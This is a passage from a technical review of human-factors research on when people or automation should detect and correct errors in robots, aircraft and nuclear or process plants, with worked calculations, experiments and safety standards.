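Training can partly solve the problem if people experience a failure in a simulator before they experience one at work. Telling them that the automation can fail is cheaper, but does not give them practice in recognising or responding to a failure. Neither method keeps them expecting failures for several years.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

People may cope worse with a failure when the automation normally does more for them, because they become complacent and get less practice. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As the degree of automation increased, people performed better and had less work while the automation worked properly, but they performed worse when it failed. They also had poorer situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was happening and what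 was likely to happen next. Wickens named this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

The most important distinction for the delay may be between automation that helps a person understand a situation and automation that chooses or carries out the action. If an aid marks two aircraft on converging paths, the controller still has to study them, but if it separates the aircraft by itself, the controller has no reason to know they were ever close.

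Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of the evidence came from simple laboratory tasks, often with students. They had tested experienced operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator, varying how much of a checklist was automated, and had not found the effect. They argued that it may not extend to complex work done by experts. This objection is serious because those experts are the people for whom designers want to use the finding.

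Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was too small and that its measure of situation awareness had not been validated. They also objected that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted the operators' ratings, which were less favourable to the higher degrees of automation, and had not compared routine with abnormal conditions. Finally, they pointed out that the failure was in a valve, not the automation. This last objection is the weakest, because automation in real plants often goes wrong when the equipment it controls has failed.

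The small size of the experiment is a greater problem. It involved eight teams of three, so there were only eight measurements for each degree of automation. Each team also went through four scenarios, all with a valve stuck open. The operators were very unlikely to be surprised after the first, and surprise is a large part of what makes higher automation risky. The checklist was also their only task, so they had little reason to look away from it.

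So the experiment cannot rule out an effect among experts, but its weaknesses don't prove that there is one. Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study of 20 experienced air traffic controllers comes closer to a test. The controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.14).

A more recent experiment answers the objection about numbers, though not the one about realism. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. The students had to stop pairs of aircraft from coming too close to each other, and one of two systems helped them:

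- The system with the lower degree of automation coloured every pair at the same altitude on converging paths. The student judged whether they would come too close and, if so, changed the altitude of one.
- The system with the higher degree changed the altitude itself as soon as the student had accepted the second aircraft into the sector.

Each system handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and silently missed the same six. When students resolved a missed conflict, those with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group. Both groups resolved about the same number of missed conflicts, and any difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

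A likely reason for the extra 12 seconds is that students with the lower degree of automation had to keep studying pairs of aircraft, so they knew the traffic better when the system missed a pair. Loss of skill is an unlikely reason, because every student had spent an hour judging whether pairs of aircraft would conflict and half an hour controlling traffic by hand before the main experiment.

The groups differed by 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, a comparison of two conditions with only eight teams would detect an effect of that size about one time in five, if each team's scores in the two conditions were moderately correlated. The nuclear simulator study, which found no effect, could therefore have missed one this large. Still, the students were beginners, and the automation missed one conflict in five, far more than an air traffic service would tolerate.

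Griffiths and colleagues asked the students every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue and trust on a scale from 1 to 10. When a student's workload was one point above that student's own average, the odds of resolving the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. With higher trust, the odds rose by a factor of 1.36, which fits poorly with the view that trust makes people complacent. An earlier study by the same group had found that rising trust slowed people down, by almost ten seconds per point for those who trusted the automation most, but the new experiment did not reproduce this. Perhaps the students trusted the system more once they had learned when it would fail. Either way, self-reported trust is a poor measure of how often people check the automation.

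More automation can also make the correction itself worse. In a second experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, 30 maritime students used one of two diagnostic aids that gave the same advice. One required them to enter readings from the faulty subsystem, and the other did everything automatically. Students with the fully automatic aid took more incorrect actions. When the students later worked without an aid, those who had entered the readings themselves approached problems in a more structured way. Designers may therefore have to leave supervisors some routine work to get better corrections.

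### People were stricter with the better robot

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people missed a smaller share of a robot's errors when the robot was more reliable. They had expected the opposite, on the reasoning that people check reliable automation less. Sixty participants each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. If the arm seemed to be going wrong, the participant could take hold of it and push it to the right place. Half of the participants had a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75 per cent of its attempts without help, and the other half had an incompetent one, which would have succeeded in 25 per cent.

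| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that would fail without help | 16 of 64 | 48 of 64 |
| Failures that participants did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that participants corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |

This is about five uncorrected failures per person with the incompetent robot and fewer than one with the competent robot. Participants also stepped in earlier with the competent robot. When the arm took the shortest path, they touched the competent robot 13.5 seconds after it began to move and the incompetent robot after 14.3 seconds. When the arm exaggerated its movement to make its goal clearer, the times were 13.6 and 14.8 seconds. Wang and colleagues found no such difference when the arm's movement disguised its goal.

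The difference in timing is harder to interpret than the difference in misses. Wang and colleagues included all corrections in the average time, even needless ones. The rates in the table imply that nearly a quarter of the corrections to the competent robot were needless, compared with about 1 per cent for the incompetent one. If people made these needless corrections early, before the arm's goal was clear, the average time would be lower even if people responded no faster to real errors. The times also run from the start of the movement, but the error may have become visible only later.

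Wang and colleagues suggest that participants expected more of the competent robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, while they gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The figures for misses and needless corrections fit this explanation well. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such decisions, separates how well people can tell errors from correct actions from how ready they are to intervene. If *H* is the share of failures that people correct and *F* the share of successes that they correct needlessly, their ability to tell the two apart is

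*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal distribution. The average rates give a *d*′ of about 3.2 for the competent robot and 3.3 for the incompetent one. This is only a rough calculation, because it uses group averages, but it suggests that both groups could recognise failures about equally well. Participants with the incompetent robot simply wanted more evidence before they touched it.

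This is the opposite of what would help prevent errors, because when three out of four attempts will fail, even a slight doubt is a good reason to intervene. Effort may have contributed, since people supervising the incompetent robot had 48 failures to correct by pushing the arm, three times as many as the others. Participants might also have treated some failures as part of the robot's learning, because the experimenters had told everyone that it was learning from their corrections.

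This does not refute the research on complacency, because the tasks were very different. Parasuraman's participants had two other tasks that needed constant attention, so their misses probably came from not looking at the engine display. Wang's participants had only one arm to watch, directly in front of them, and believed they would earn more if it succeeded more often, so their misses probably came from a decision not to act rather than from not looking.

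The robots were also much less reliable than most automation in service. Even the competent one was heading for failure in one of every four attempts, so nobody could safely stop watching it. People may become stricter as a robot improves from poor to fairly good, then stop paying attention as it becomes nearly perfect. None of these experiments covers that whole range, so response delays measured with an early prototype that errs often may not apply once engineers have removed most of its errors.

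## Calculating whether the person or the automation should correct

A designer who has delay figures from a comparable situation can estimate what share of errors the supervisor will fail to correct in time and compare it with the share the automation will fail to correct. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to find good numbers for it and to decide how much weight to give unnecessary corrections.

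### What share of errors the person fails to correct

The calculation works back from the moment of harm to find *T*, the time available for the first corrective action. Suppose a robot arm's wrong movement does damage 13 seconds after it begins (all figures in this example are invented). After the first corrective action, the supervisor needs 2 seconds to steer the arm clear, and the arm then needs 1 second to halt. *T* is therefore 10 seconds.

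The designer then needs a curve for the delays. A lognormal curve often suits their lopsided shape. It assumes that the logarithms of the delays follow the ordinary bell-shaped normal curve. Two numbers describe it: the median delay *m* and the log-spread *s*, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the delays. Among the errors that the person responds to at all, the share with a late response is

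1 − Φ(ln(*T*/*m*)/*s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. If *T* equals *m*, the logarithm is zero and half of the responses come too late. A designer who knows only the median and the time within which 90 per cent of people respond can estimate *s* by dividing the second time by the first, taking the logarithm and dividing by 1.28.

Misses come on top. If the person never responds to a share *p* of the errors, the share left uncorrected is

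*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × [1 − Φ(ln(*T*/*m*)/*s*)].

In the example, *m* is 6 seconds, *s* is 0.6 and *p* is 5 per cent. With 10 seconds available, ln(10/6) is 0.51, and dividing by 0.6 gives 0.85. Φ(0.85) is 0.80, so 20 per cent of the responses come too late. The share of errors left uncorrected is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 24 per cent.

If the automation could instead detect 95 per cent of the errors and repair 80 per cent of those, it would correct 76 per cent of all errors and leave 24 per cent. If it acts within a fraction of a second, these shares are the same for every time in the table.

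| Time available | Late, among responses | Person fails to correct | Automation fails to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 62% | 64% | 24% |
| 10 s | 20% | 24% | 24% |
| 20 s | 2% | 7% | 24% |

The automation is much better when the error leaves 5 seconds, and the person is much better when it leaves 20. The break-even time is

*T*\* = *m* e^(*sz*),

where *z* is the value for which Φ(*z*) = (1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*), and *a* is the share that the automation fails to correct. Here 0.76/0.95 is 0.80, so *z* is 0.84 and *T*\* is 9.9 seconds. The break-even time is proportional to the median: if the supervisors' real median is 9 seconds instead of 6, it rises to 14.9 seconds. If the automation leaves fewer errors than the person misses outright, there is no break-even time, because extra seconds do not help a person who never notices.

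The log-spread matters as much as the median, and the 0.6 in the example may be optimistic. In a lognormal distribution, the mean is *m* e^(*s*²/2). Beringer and Harris's pilots had a median of 8.5 seconds and a mean of 16.5 seconds for the slow roll, which implies a log-spread of about 1.15. This figure is rough because the pilots fell into two groups with different habits. With that spread, the supervisor in the example would fail to correct 19 per cent of errors within 20 seconds, instead of 7 per cent. The failure rate within 5 seconds would fall from 64 to 58 per cent, since a wider spread also means more very quick responses.

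### False corrections

Automation that looks for errors will sometimes "correct" an action that was right. Suppose it does this to 1 per cent of such actions, and 20 of every 1,000 actions are errors. The other 980 actions produce 9.8 false corrections, about twice as many as the 4.8 errors it leaves uncorrected.

Whether this matters depends on what a false correction costs. If the arm puts down a correct object and picks it up again, the cost is a few seconds, but an emergency stop may spoil a whole batch of product. Let *r* be the cost of a false correction divided by the cost of an uncorrected error. Per 1,000 actions, in units of one uncorrected error, the automation costs 4.8 + 9.8*r*. The person costs 12.8 with 5 seconds available, 4.7 with 10 seconds and 1.4 with 20 seconds, assuming for the moment that people make no false corrections. The break-even time then falls as *r* rises:

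| Cost of a false correction, relative to an uncorrected error | Break-even time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 s |
| 0.1 | 9.0 s |
| 0.5 | 6.4 s |
| 1 | 4.3 s |

With 5 seconds available, the automation remains the better choice until a false correction does about four-fifths as much harm as an uncorrected error. If only 2 actions in 1,000 are errors, that limit drops to less than a tenth, because the automation has ten times fewer errors to repair but just as many sound actions to spoil. So as a system becomes more reliable, its automatic corrector has to become more selective to be worth keeping.

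People make false corrections too. In Wang and colleagues' study, participants corrected between 2 and 10 per cent of the robot's error-free attempts. If the supervisor in the example corrected 2 per cent of such attempts and *r* were 0.5, the loss would be 11.2 with the person correcting, even with 20 seconds available, and 9.7 with the automation correcting. The automation would be the better choice even though it would leave three times as many errors uncorrected.

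*Human versus automation in responding to failures* presents a general criterion of this kind, based on expected value. The designer has to supply the chances of a miss and of a false alarm for both the person and the automation, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability that a failure occurs in the first place. In a simple version, let *e* be the share of actions that are errors and *f* the share of sound actions that the person or the automation falsely corrects. The automation is the better choice if

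*e* (*q*(person) − *q*(automation)) > (1 − *e*) *r* (*f*(automation) − *f*(person)).

The left side is the harm that the automation would prevent but the person would not. The right side is the extra harm from the automation's false corrections.

The designer can try to reduce false corrections by having the automation wait for more evidence. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analysed this for a car whose driver has not reacted to sudden braking by the car in front. The car's computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes. Let *D* be the chance that the computer recognises the danger, *B* the chance that it correctly judges that the driver is not braking, and *W* the chance that the driver acts on a warning. If the two judgements fail independently, then

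P(warning prevents the accident) = *D* × *B* × *W*,

P(automatic braking prevents the accident) = *D* × *B*.

Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning in this model, because *W* is at most 1 and the model assumes that the brakes work. Both kinds of help go wrong equally often in safe traffic, but a needless warning may make the driver distrust the system, while needless braking may cause a collision from behind. If the driver is already braking and the computer does not detect this, automatic braking does little harm, since the car only slows more strongly than the driver expects.

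Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a later decision gives the computer more information but the driver less time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the driver has to brake within 4 seconds of the danger arising, and responds to warnings with a median delay of 1.5 seconds and a log-spread of 0.4. A warning after 1 second leaves 3 seconds, and 96 per cent of responses come in time. If the computer takes another second to collect more evidence, only 76 per cent do. A system that brakes by itself could use that extra second, as long as the brakes can still stop the car in time. So when time is short, waiting for better evidence strengthens the case for automatic correction.

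### Rejected take-offs

In the examples so far, the time available is fixed for each kind of error. When an aircraft's engine fails during take-off, the time available depends on the aircraft's speed, and the correct response changes as it accelerates. The pilot should stop on the runway if the engine fails below V1, the take-off decision speed, and otherwise continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions.

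The rule is simple, but as Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, explains, the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and pull back the throttles. Inagaki modelled the decision in a series of papers from 1997 to 2000, assuming that:

- the sensor that reports an engine failure can give a false alert;
- the pilot may misread the situation, since a blown tyre or a bird strike can cause similar symptoms, and may be unable to tell whether the alert is true;
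- wrong and late decisions have costs that depend on the situation.

Inagaki then compared the expected loss after an alert, depending on who had the authority to decide. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances. In the original paper on rejected take-offs, Inagaki concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

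A much simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows why the speed matters. Suppose that the aircraft gains 5 knots a second and that pilots' response times are lognormal, with a median of 1.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.4. Given enough time, pilots make the wrong decision in 4 per cent of cases, while the computer does so in 10 per cent at any speed. If an engine fails 50 knots below V1, the pilot has 10 seconds. Hardly any pilot would begin to stop after V1, so the pilot is the better choice. If it fails 5 knots below V1, the pilot has 1 second, and 84 per cent of the pilots who decide to stop would begin too late. The computer is then far better, even though it makes more wrong decisions. If a late decision is as bad as a wrong one, the computer should take over at about 14 knots below V1.

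Inagaki's result is a mathematical proof, so it depends on its assumptions, and the speed at which authority should pass from the pilot to the computer depends on the numbers for the particular aircraft. But the general pattern follows whenever the pilot's judgement is better than the computer's and time runs out before the pilot can use it. Anything that reduces the pilot's hesitation would extend the range of speeds at which the pilot should decide.

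One way to do so is to change the display. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" afterwards, and the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki proved that, within the model, if the pilot is to keep authority at all times, the display must directly support the decision, for instance by showing "Go" or "Abort". *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which such messages worked better than the usual caution. It also notes that the advice can expire within moments, which may affect pilots' trust in the automation and confidence in themselves. According to Inagaki, decisions were still less accurate with the better display than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

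Some aircraft already withhold information from the pilot after V1. If a sensor detects an engine fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1. The pilot has to keep flying anyway, and an alarm might prompt a dangerous attempt to stop.

### Fixed times in nuclear and process plants

A nuclear plant's safety analysis may take credit for an operator's action (count on it happening) only if the plant leaves enough time for it, even if a calculation favours leaving the action to the operator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the question in 1978. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, plants then relied on operators to respond to some disturbances. In some pressurised-water reactors, operators also had to switch the emergency cooling by hand from injecting water to recirculating it after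 a pipe broke, and how soon they had to do it depended on the size of the break. The NRC therefore looked for a time criterion that would also determine when a plant needed automatic actuation.

ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), an early edition of the American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, set requirements for deciding whether an operator could perform a safety action or an automatic protection system had to do so. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) specified how much time designers of light-water reactors had to allow before they could count on an operator's action. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), was reaffirmed in October 2024. Its scope covers methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking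 and documenting the time requirements of manual actions. That wording suggests that each plant's own analysis plays a larger role than in the earlier editions.

The minimum times in such a standard provide an adequate safety margin for the design, according to an earlier edition in the catalogue of GlobalSpec, a supplier of engineering standards. They are not estimates of how long operators take. The earlier edition also states that they are not a basis for the action times in procedures or training and do not set staffing requirements.

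Minimum times need to be much longer than typical delays because nuclear designers can tolerate very few failures. Suppose that crews complete the diagnosis and begin the action after a median of 4 minutes, with a log-spread of 0.6 and no misses (invented figures). They would be late in 1.4 per cent of cases with 15 minutes available, and in 0.4 per cent with 20 minutes. An automatic system that fails once in a thousand demands would still be more reliable than the crew, even though 20 minutes is five times the crew's median delay.

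Some analyses use an even simpler rule. In licensing studies for Korean plants, analysts commonly assume that the operator does nothing for the first 30 minutes of an event, regardless of how often such events occur. If the plant stays safe for 30 minutes without help, analysts don't need to settle the median and spread of operators' response times. But the rule ignores most of what the operator could do in that time, so it may make a plant look less safe than it is or lead its designers to automate actions that people would do well.

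In process plants, such as refineries, engineers consider the question separately for each alarm. Under ISA-18.2, an American standard for managing alarms, a signal is an alarm only if it requires a timely response from the operator, so engineers have to determine what the operator should do and how long there is to do it. In IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, the process safety time is the interval between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if nothing intervenes, which corresponds to the 13 seconds in the robot arm example. Engineers have to subtract the time the valves take to move and the process takes to respond before they can judge whether an operator would be quick enough.

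Operating rules may also set a fixed response time. According to Inagaki, pilots should begin to climb or descend within five seconds of an instruction from an airliner's collision-avoidance system. Such a rule does not show how many pilots respond in time.

### Where the time curves come from

Analysts of nuclear safety were using curves like the one above decades ago. They call them time-reliability curves, because each shows the chance that a control-room crew has still not responded as time passes. One of the best-known methods is human cognitive reliability (HCR), which dates from the 1980s. The analyst estimates the crew's median response time and adjusts it for experience, stress and the quality of the control room. The analyst also decides which type of behaviour the task requires: practised skill, following a rule, or reasoning from knowledge about an unfamiliar situation. If *x*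 is the time available divided by the adjusted median, the chance that the crew has not responded is

P = exp(−[(*x* − *g*)/*h*]^*b*).

The constants *g*, *h* and *b* depend on the type of behaviour:

| Behaviour | *g* | *h* | *b* | P at the median | P at twice the median | P at three times the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 | 50% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Rule | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 | 50% | 12% | 3.1% |
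| Knowledge | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 50% | 19% | 8.1% |

The choice of behaviour type therefore makes little difference near the median but a large difference later. At three times the median, an analyst who classifies the task as skill gets a failure probability more than 200 times lower than one who classifies it as reasoning from knowledge. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) tested the method against operators' response times in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The times agreed with the method's basic framework, but the results were very sensitive to the type of behaviour, which the analyst has to judge. The study also questioned the proposed ways of estimating the median, on which the results also depend.

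Later simulator data led to a revised method, HCR/ORE, which replaces the three curves with the lognormal formula used in this section. ORE stands for operator reliability experiments, a project sponsored by the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) that measured how crews performed in plant simulators. Idaho National Laboratory's *Simulation and Non Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* (2014) includes these experiments in its summary of the data that support such methods. Outsiders cannot easily check all of them, because *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology* notes that some of its sources are EPRI reports that the public can obtain only under licence and for a fee.

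Simulator data are also limited because crews expect something to happen and may behave differently than they would in the plant. The number of crews is usually small too. If twelve crews all respond within 20 minutes, the true share of late crews could still be as high as 22 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. A claim that only 1 crew in 1,000 would be late then depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

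*Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* examines how long people take over small steps of a task, using simplified simulators to add to the data from full-scale ones. This should help show the shape of the distribution of completion times for routine steps. It is less useful to a designer who wants to know how long a supervisor takes to notice a silent failure, because the supervisor has to notice the failure before starting any procedure.

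### Where the calculation fails

The calculation works only for errors that somebody has thought of. The automation's detection rate of 95 per cent comes from a list of known errors that its designers built it to detect. If a fifth of the errors in service are of kinds that nobody foresaw, and the automation corrects none of them, it leaves 39 per cent of all errors uncorrected instead of 24, and the break-even time in the first example falls from 9.9 to 7.4 seconds. The new break-even time is correct only if the person handles unforeseen errors as quickly as familiar ones, which is unlikely. Nobody can measure the share of unforeseen errors in advance, so the designer can only try several values and see whether the choice changes.

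The delay also depends on how much of the work is automated, since people who supervise more automation tend to become complacent and lose practice. If misses in the first example rose from 5 to 30 per cent because the supervisors had less to do, they would fail to correct 32 per cent of errors with 20 seconds available, and the automation would be the better choice at 20 seconds too. A designer who repeats the calculation after each increase in automation may find that it increasingly favours automation, even though the automation has not improved. For the same reason, a person backing up the automation may catch a smaller share of its failures than before.

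The result also depends on whether the designer counts only the errors corrected in time or also the operator's mental load. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant, in which the operators have to stop the flow of coolant through a pipe after a tube has ruptured. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared automation that acted only with the operator's approval, automation that acted unless the operator objected in time, and automation that acted first and informed the operator afterwards. Acting unless the operator objected took the least time on average, while acting first put the least mental load on the operator.

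Finally, some harms have no deadline after which correction is useless. If a valve sticks open and a tank loses a litre a second, each second of delay adds the same loss, so the designer should compare expected losses instead of the shares of late responses. With the figures from the first example, the supervisor's responses take 7.2 seconds on average. Suppose an inspection finds any remaining leak after ten minutes. The expected loss is then 0.95 × 7.2 + 0.05 × 600, or about 37 litres, including 30 from the few misses. Automation that closes 76 per cent of the leaks after one second and leaves the others until the inspection would lose about 145 litres. The person is now a much better choice, however quick the automation is. Inspecting after one minute would reduce the losses to about 10 litres with the person and 15 with the automation, a larger gain than the designer could get from choosing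 the right corrector.

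## What experiments found when people or automation corrected the errors

The calculation requires figures for how well people and automation each correct the same errors. The direct way to get them is to introduce identical errors into two versions of a system, have people correct them in one and automation in the other, and count the errors that remain. The experiments below, three with robots and one in a flight simulator, each did only part of this. Their lessons for a designer depend on who detected the errors and who could correct them.

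### People detected and corrected

Lin and colleagues left both jobs to the person. In the first of their two studies with the sorting robot, the arm made no errors. Supervisory control was the quickest arrangement and also involved people least. An eye tracker showed that participants looked at the targets or the inset camera view for 48 per cent of the task under supervisory control, 63 per cent under shared control and 71 per cent under manual control. Not watching did no harm in these trials, but a brief error would have had a fair chance of happening while participants were looking away.

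The second study added one to three errors to each run of six actions. Some were sequence errors, in which the arm went for the wrong object or box, and others were precision errors, in which it missed the object or set it down off target. Each of the 13 participants completed 12 runs, half under supervisory control and half under shared control.

Seven of the 78 supervised runs and five of the 78 shared-control runs failed. Each set contained 156 planted errors. If every failed run had one uncorrected error, people left about 4.5 per cent of the errors uncorrected when supervising and about 3 per cent under shared control. Some of the failures may have come from the participants' own steering, and a difference of two runs is too small to favour either arrangement. The rates are low, but the errors were frequent enough to give people good reason to keep watching. Lin and colleagues did not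 measure how long people took to notice an error, so the study provides no data on response delays.

Three errors in a row made the work slower and physically harder than one error did in most comparisons. Even so, participants using supervisory control usually let the robot do five or six of the six actions and took over only to fix its mistakes. Twelve of the 13 participants preferred supervisory control if errors were occasional. If errors were frequent, five still preferred it and five preferred to do everything by hand.

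The effort of correcting errors also affected willingness to use the automation. 12 of the 13 were more willing to use it when its errors were missed grasps, which meant a shorter detour for the arm than wrong objects did. Three participants disliked the higher degree of automation because switching to manual control for each correction was tedious. Another liked it even on an unreliable robot because it left time for other duties. That preference is sensible, but a supervisor who spends the time on other duties will probably notice the next error later.

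These preferences all concern ways of correcting by hand. The robot never corrected an error itself, so the study doesn't show whether it would have done better or worse than the participants. The same is true of the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which people pushed a robot arm to the right place.

### The robot detected and the person chose

In *Design of a High-level Teleoperation Interface*, White, Bisland and colleagues had the robot detect failed grasps and a person decide how to respond. The 25 participants had a humanoid robot stack three cups into a pyramid, choosing each action on a screen. A camera tracked a marker on each cup. If the cup did not rise when the arm tried to lift it, the robot reported a failed grasp and opened a window with three choices: try again, continue or cancel. The participant checked the camera view and picked one.

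The "Continue" option existed because the detector raised false alarms. In a pilot study it caught more than 95 per cent of failed grasps, but up to 30 per cent of its detections could be false because something blocked the camera's view of the marker. The robot therefore watched for failures, which people do badly over long periods, and the person judged which detections were real.

Whether that sorting is worth the person's time depends on what a needless retry costs. Let *g* be the share of detections that are false, *r* the time a retry takes and *c* the time the person takes to answer. Asking the person saves time only if

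*g* × *r* > *c*.

If 30 per cent of detections are false, a retry takes 15 seconds and the supervisor answers in 5 seconds (the two times are invented), asking saves on average 4.5 seconds of needless retrying per detection but takes 5, so the robot might as well retry without asking. If the supervisor is busy and takes a minute to answer, asking is worse. Asking becomes better if a needless retry can do damage, for example by knocking over the cups already stacked.

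White and colleagues introduced positioning errors in 15, 30 or 45 per cent of the robot's attempts to pick up a cup. If every retry carries the same risk as the first attempt, picking up three cups takes an average of about 3.5, 4.3 and 5.5 attempts respectively. Completion times rose with the error rate. Participants' workload ratings hardly changed, and only frustration differed significantly, between the 15 and 45 per cent conditions. At the lower error rates, 19 of the 25 participants preferred the new interface to a gamepad that moved the robot directly. Only one person changed preference when the rate reached 45 per cent.

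White and colleagues credit the recovery function for this tolerance, and they may be right, since each extra attempt required little more than a click from the person. But every condition with planted errors included the recovery function, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of a short and easy task. The gamepad trials had no planted errors, so participants who said they would keep the new interface despite its errors were comparing it with a gamepad they had used only under good conditions.

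Retrying was also unusually well suited to the planted errors. The researchers introduced them at random, so a second attempt at the same cup could succeed, whereas a robot with a misaligned camera will miss in the same place again.

### The robot did everything

The fullest comparison comes from *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* (Small, Lee and Mann, 2018), which tested a control system with 20 participants, using a robot that drove around a mock industrial site and closed four valves in a set order. The system splits a job into steps and assigns each one to the person or the automation before work begins. It was partly a response to work on remotely operated robots by Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000), which Small and colleagues cite for the idea that operators stay engaged in a task if they do more of it themselves. Small and colleagues hoped to get the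 same benefit without giving operators extra work, by making clear in advance who would do what.

Each participant used the robot in four ways. The times are averages for reaching, finding and closing one valve. Workload is a rating from 0 to 100 on a standard questionnaire.

| Arrangement | Who judged whether the valve was closed | Who closed it | Time | Failures | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
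| Direct control | Operator | Operator | 236.4 s | 0 of 80 | 46.4 |
| Operator with goal tracking | Robot | Operator | 180.4 s | 1 of 80 | 40.2 |
| Mixed | Robot | Robot, after the operator had guided it there | 174.0 s | 12 of 80 | 37.7 |
| Full automation | Robot | Robot | 104.7 s | 15 of 80 | 22.0 |

The top two rows are the cleanest comparison in any of these experiments, since the operator drove the robot and turned the valve in both. Under direct control, the operator had to keep testing the valve until satisfied that it was shut. With goal tracking, the robot measured the strain on its wrist and detected a closed valve at once. The task took 56 seconds less with goal tracking, a saving of almost a quarter, and Small and colleagues attribute nearly all of it to the tracking. A designer can therefore save a good deal of time by automating only the detection and leaving the correction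 to the person.

Full automation was much faster still. The robot made more manipulation errors per valve than the operators did, but it made its attempts so quickly that the errors added little time. It also never had to wait for a person. In the mixed arrangement, the robot used the same program to close the valve but often stood still until the operator had set the next waypoint. Collisions were also more common when people drove.

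The 15 failures differed from the clumsy attempts. Many happened because small errors in the robot's map added up until it was lost, and trying the valve again does not help when the robot is in the wrong place. Small and colleagues had given the automation no strategy for recovering from such failures and did not allow participants to step in, so the experiment compares people with automation that had to work without human help.

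A plant would surely send someone to rescue it. Suppose that a person deals with each failed valve afterwards, and that this takes *X* seconds on average. If the average times in the table include the failed attempts, full automation takes

104.7 + 0.1875 *X*

seconds per valve, and an operator with goal tracking takes

180.4 + 0.0125 *X*.

The two approaches take the same time when *X* is about 433 seconds, or just over seven minutes. Closing a valve with goal tracking takes three minutes, which leaves about four minutes to find the robot and correct its map. If that work takes less than four minutes, letting the automation go first and having a person repair its failures is quicker. Even when *X* is 433 seconds, the operator would be busy for only 81 seconds per valve, compared with about 186 when driving the robot the whole time.

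The failure rate in this calculation is uncertain because the 80 valves came from only 20 runs, and a robot that is lost at the second valve may well fail at the third and fourth too. The calculation also assumes that someone learns of each failure immediately. If a lost robot reports success, the valve stays open until an inspection finds it.

Full automation was fastest, but more than half of the participants enjoyed goal tracking with manual control the most, and only one put full automation first. Several found it frustrating to watch the robot struggle when they could not intervene. The mixed arrangement was also frustrating. The operator was supposed to line the robot up with the valve, but the robot treated that step as finished and took control as soon as it recognised the valve. Some operators who were not yet happy with the position hid the valve from the robot's camera until they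 were. They had worked out that a bad starting position would cause a failure later, and the system gave them no other way to act on that knowledge.

### When a quick retry beats a careful correction

The valve robot raises a question for any system that can try again. Let *a* be the time that one automatic attempt takes, *s* its chance of success, and *h* the time that a person needs to do the job reliably. If every attempt has the same chance and failure does no damage, the automation needs *a*/*s* seconds on average. Retrying is therefore faster than the person if

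*s* > *a*/*h*.

If a robot took 10 seconds per attempt and a person took 40 seconds (both invented figures), the robot would be faster on average if it succeeded in more than a quarter of its attempts. A robot that often fails can therefore still finish before a careful operator.

Retries can also make a system more reliable. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026), a position paper that reports no experiment, gives an example. If a task fails 5 per cent of the time and the recovery also fails 5 per cent of the time, both fail in only 0.25 per cent of cases. That figure is right only if the two failures are independent. If half of the first failures have a lasting cause that defeats any retry, such as a damaged motor, and recovery from the other half still fails 5 per cent of the time, the task fails in 2.6 per cent of cases, more than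 ten times as often.

The robot usually can't detect directly whether a cause is lasting, but each failed attempt makes a lasting cause more likely. In another invented example, the robot can never grasp 5 per cent of objects, and each attempt at any other object succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the object is impossible | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
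|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% |

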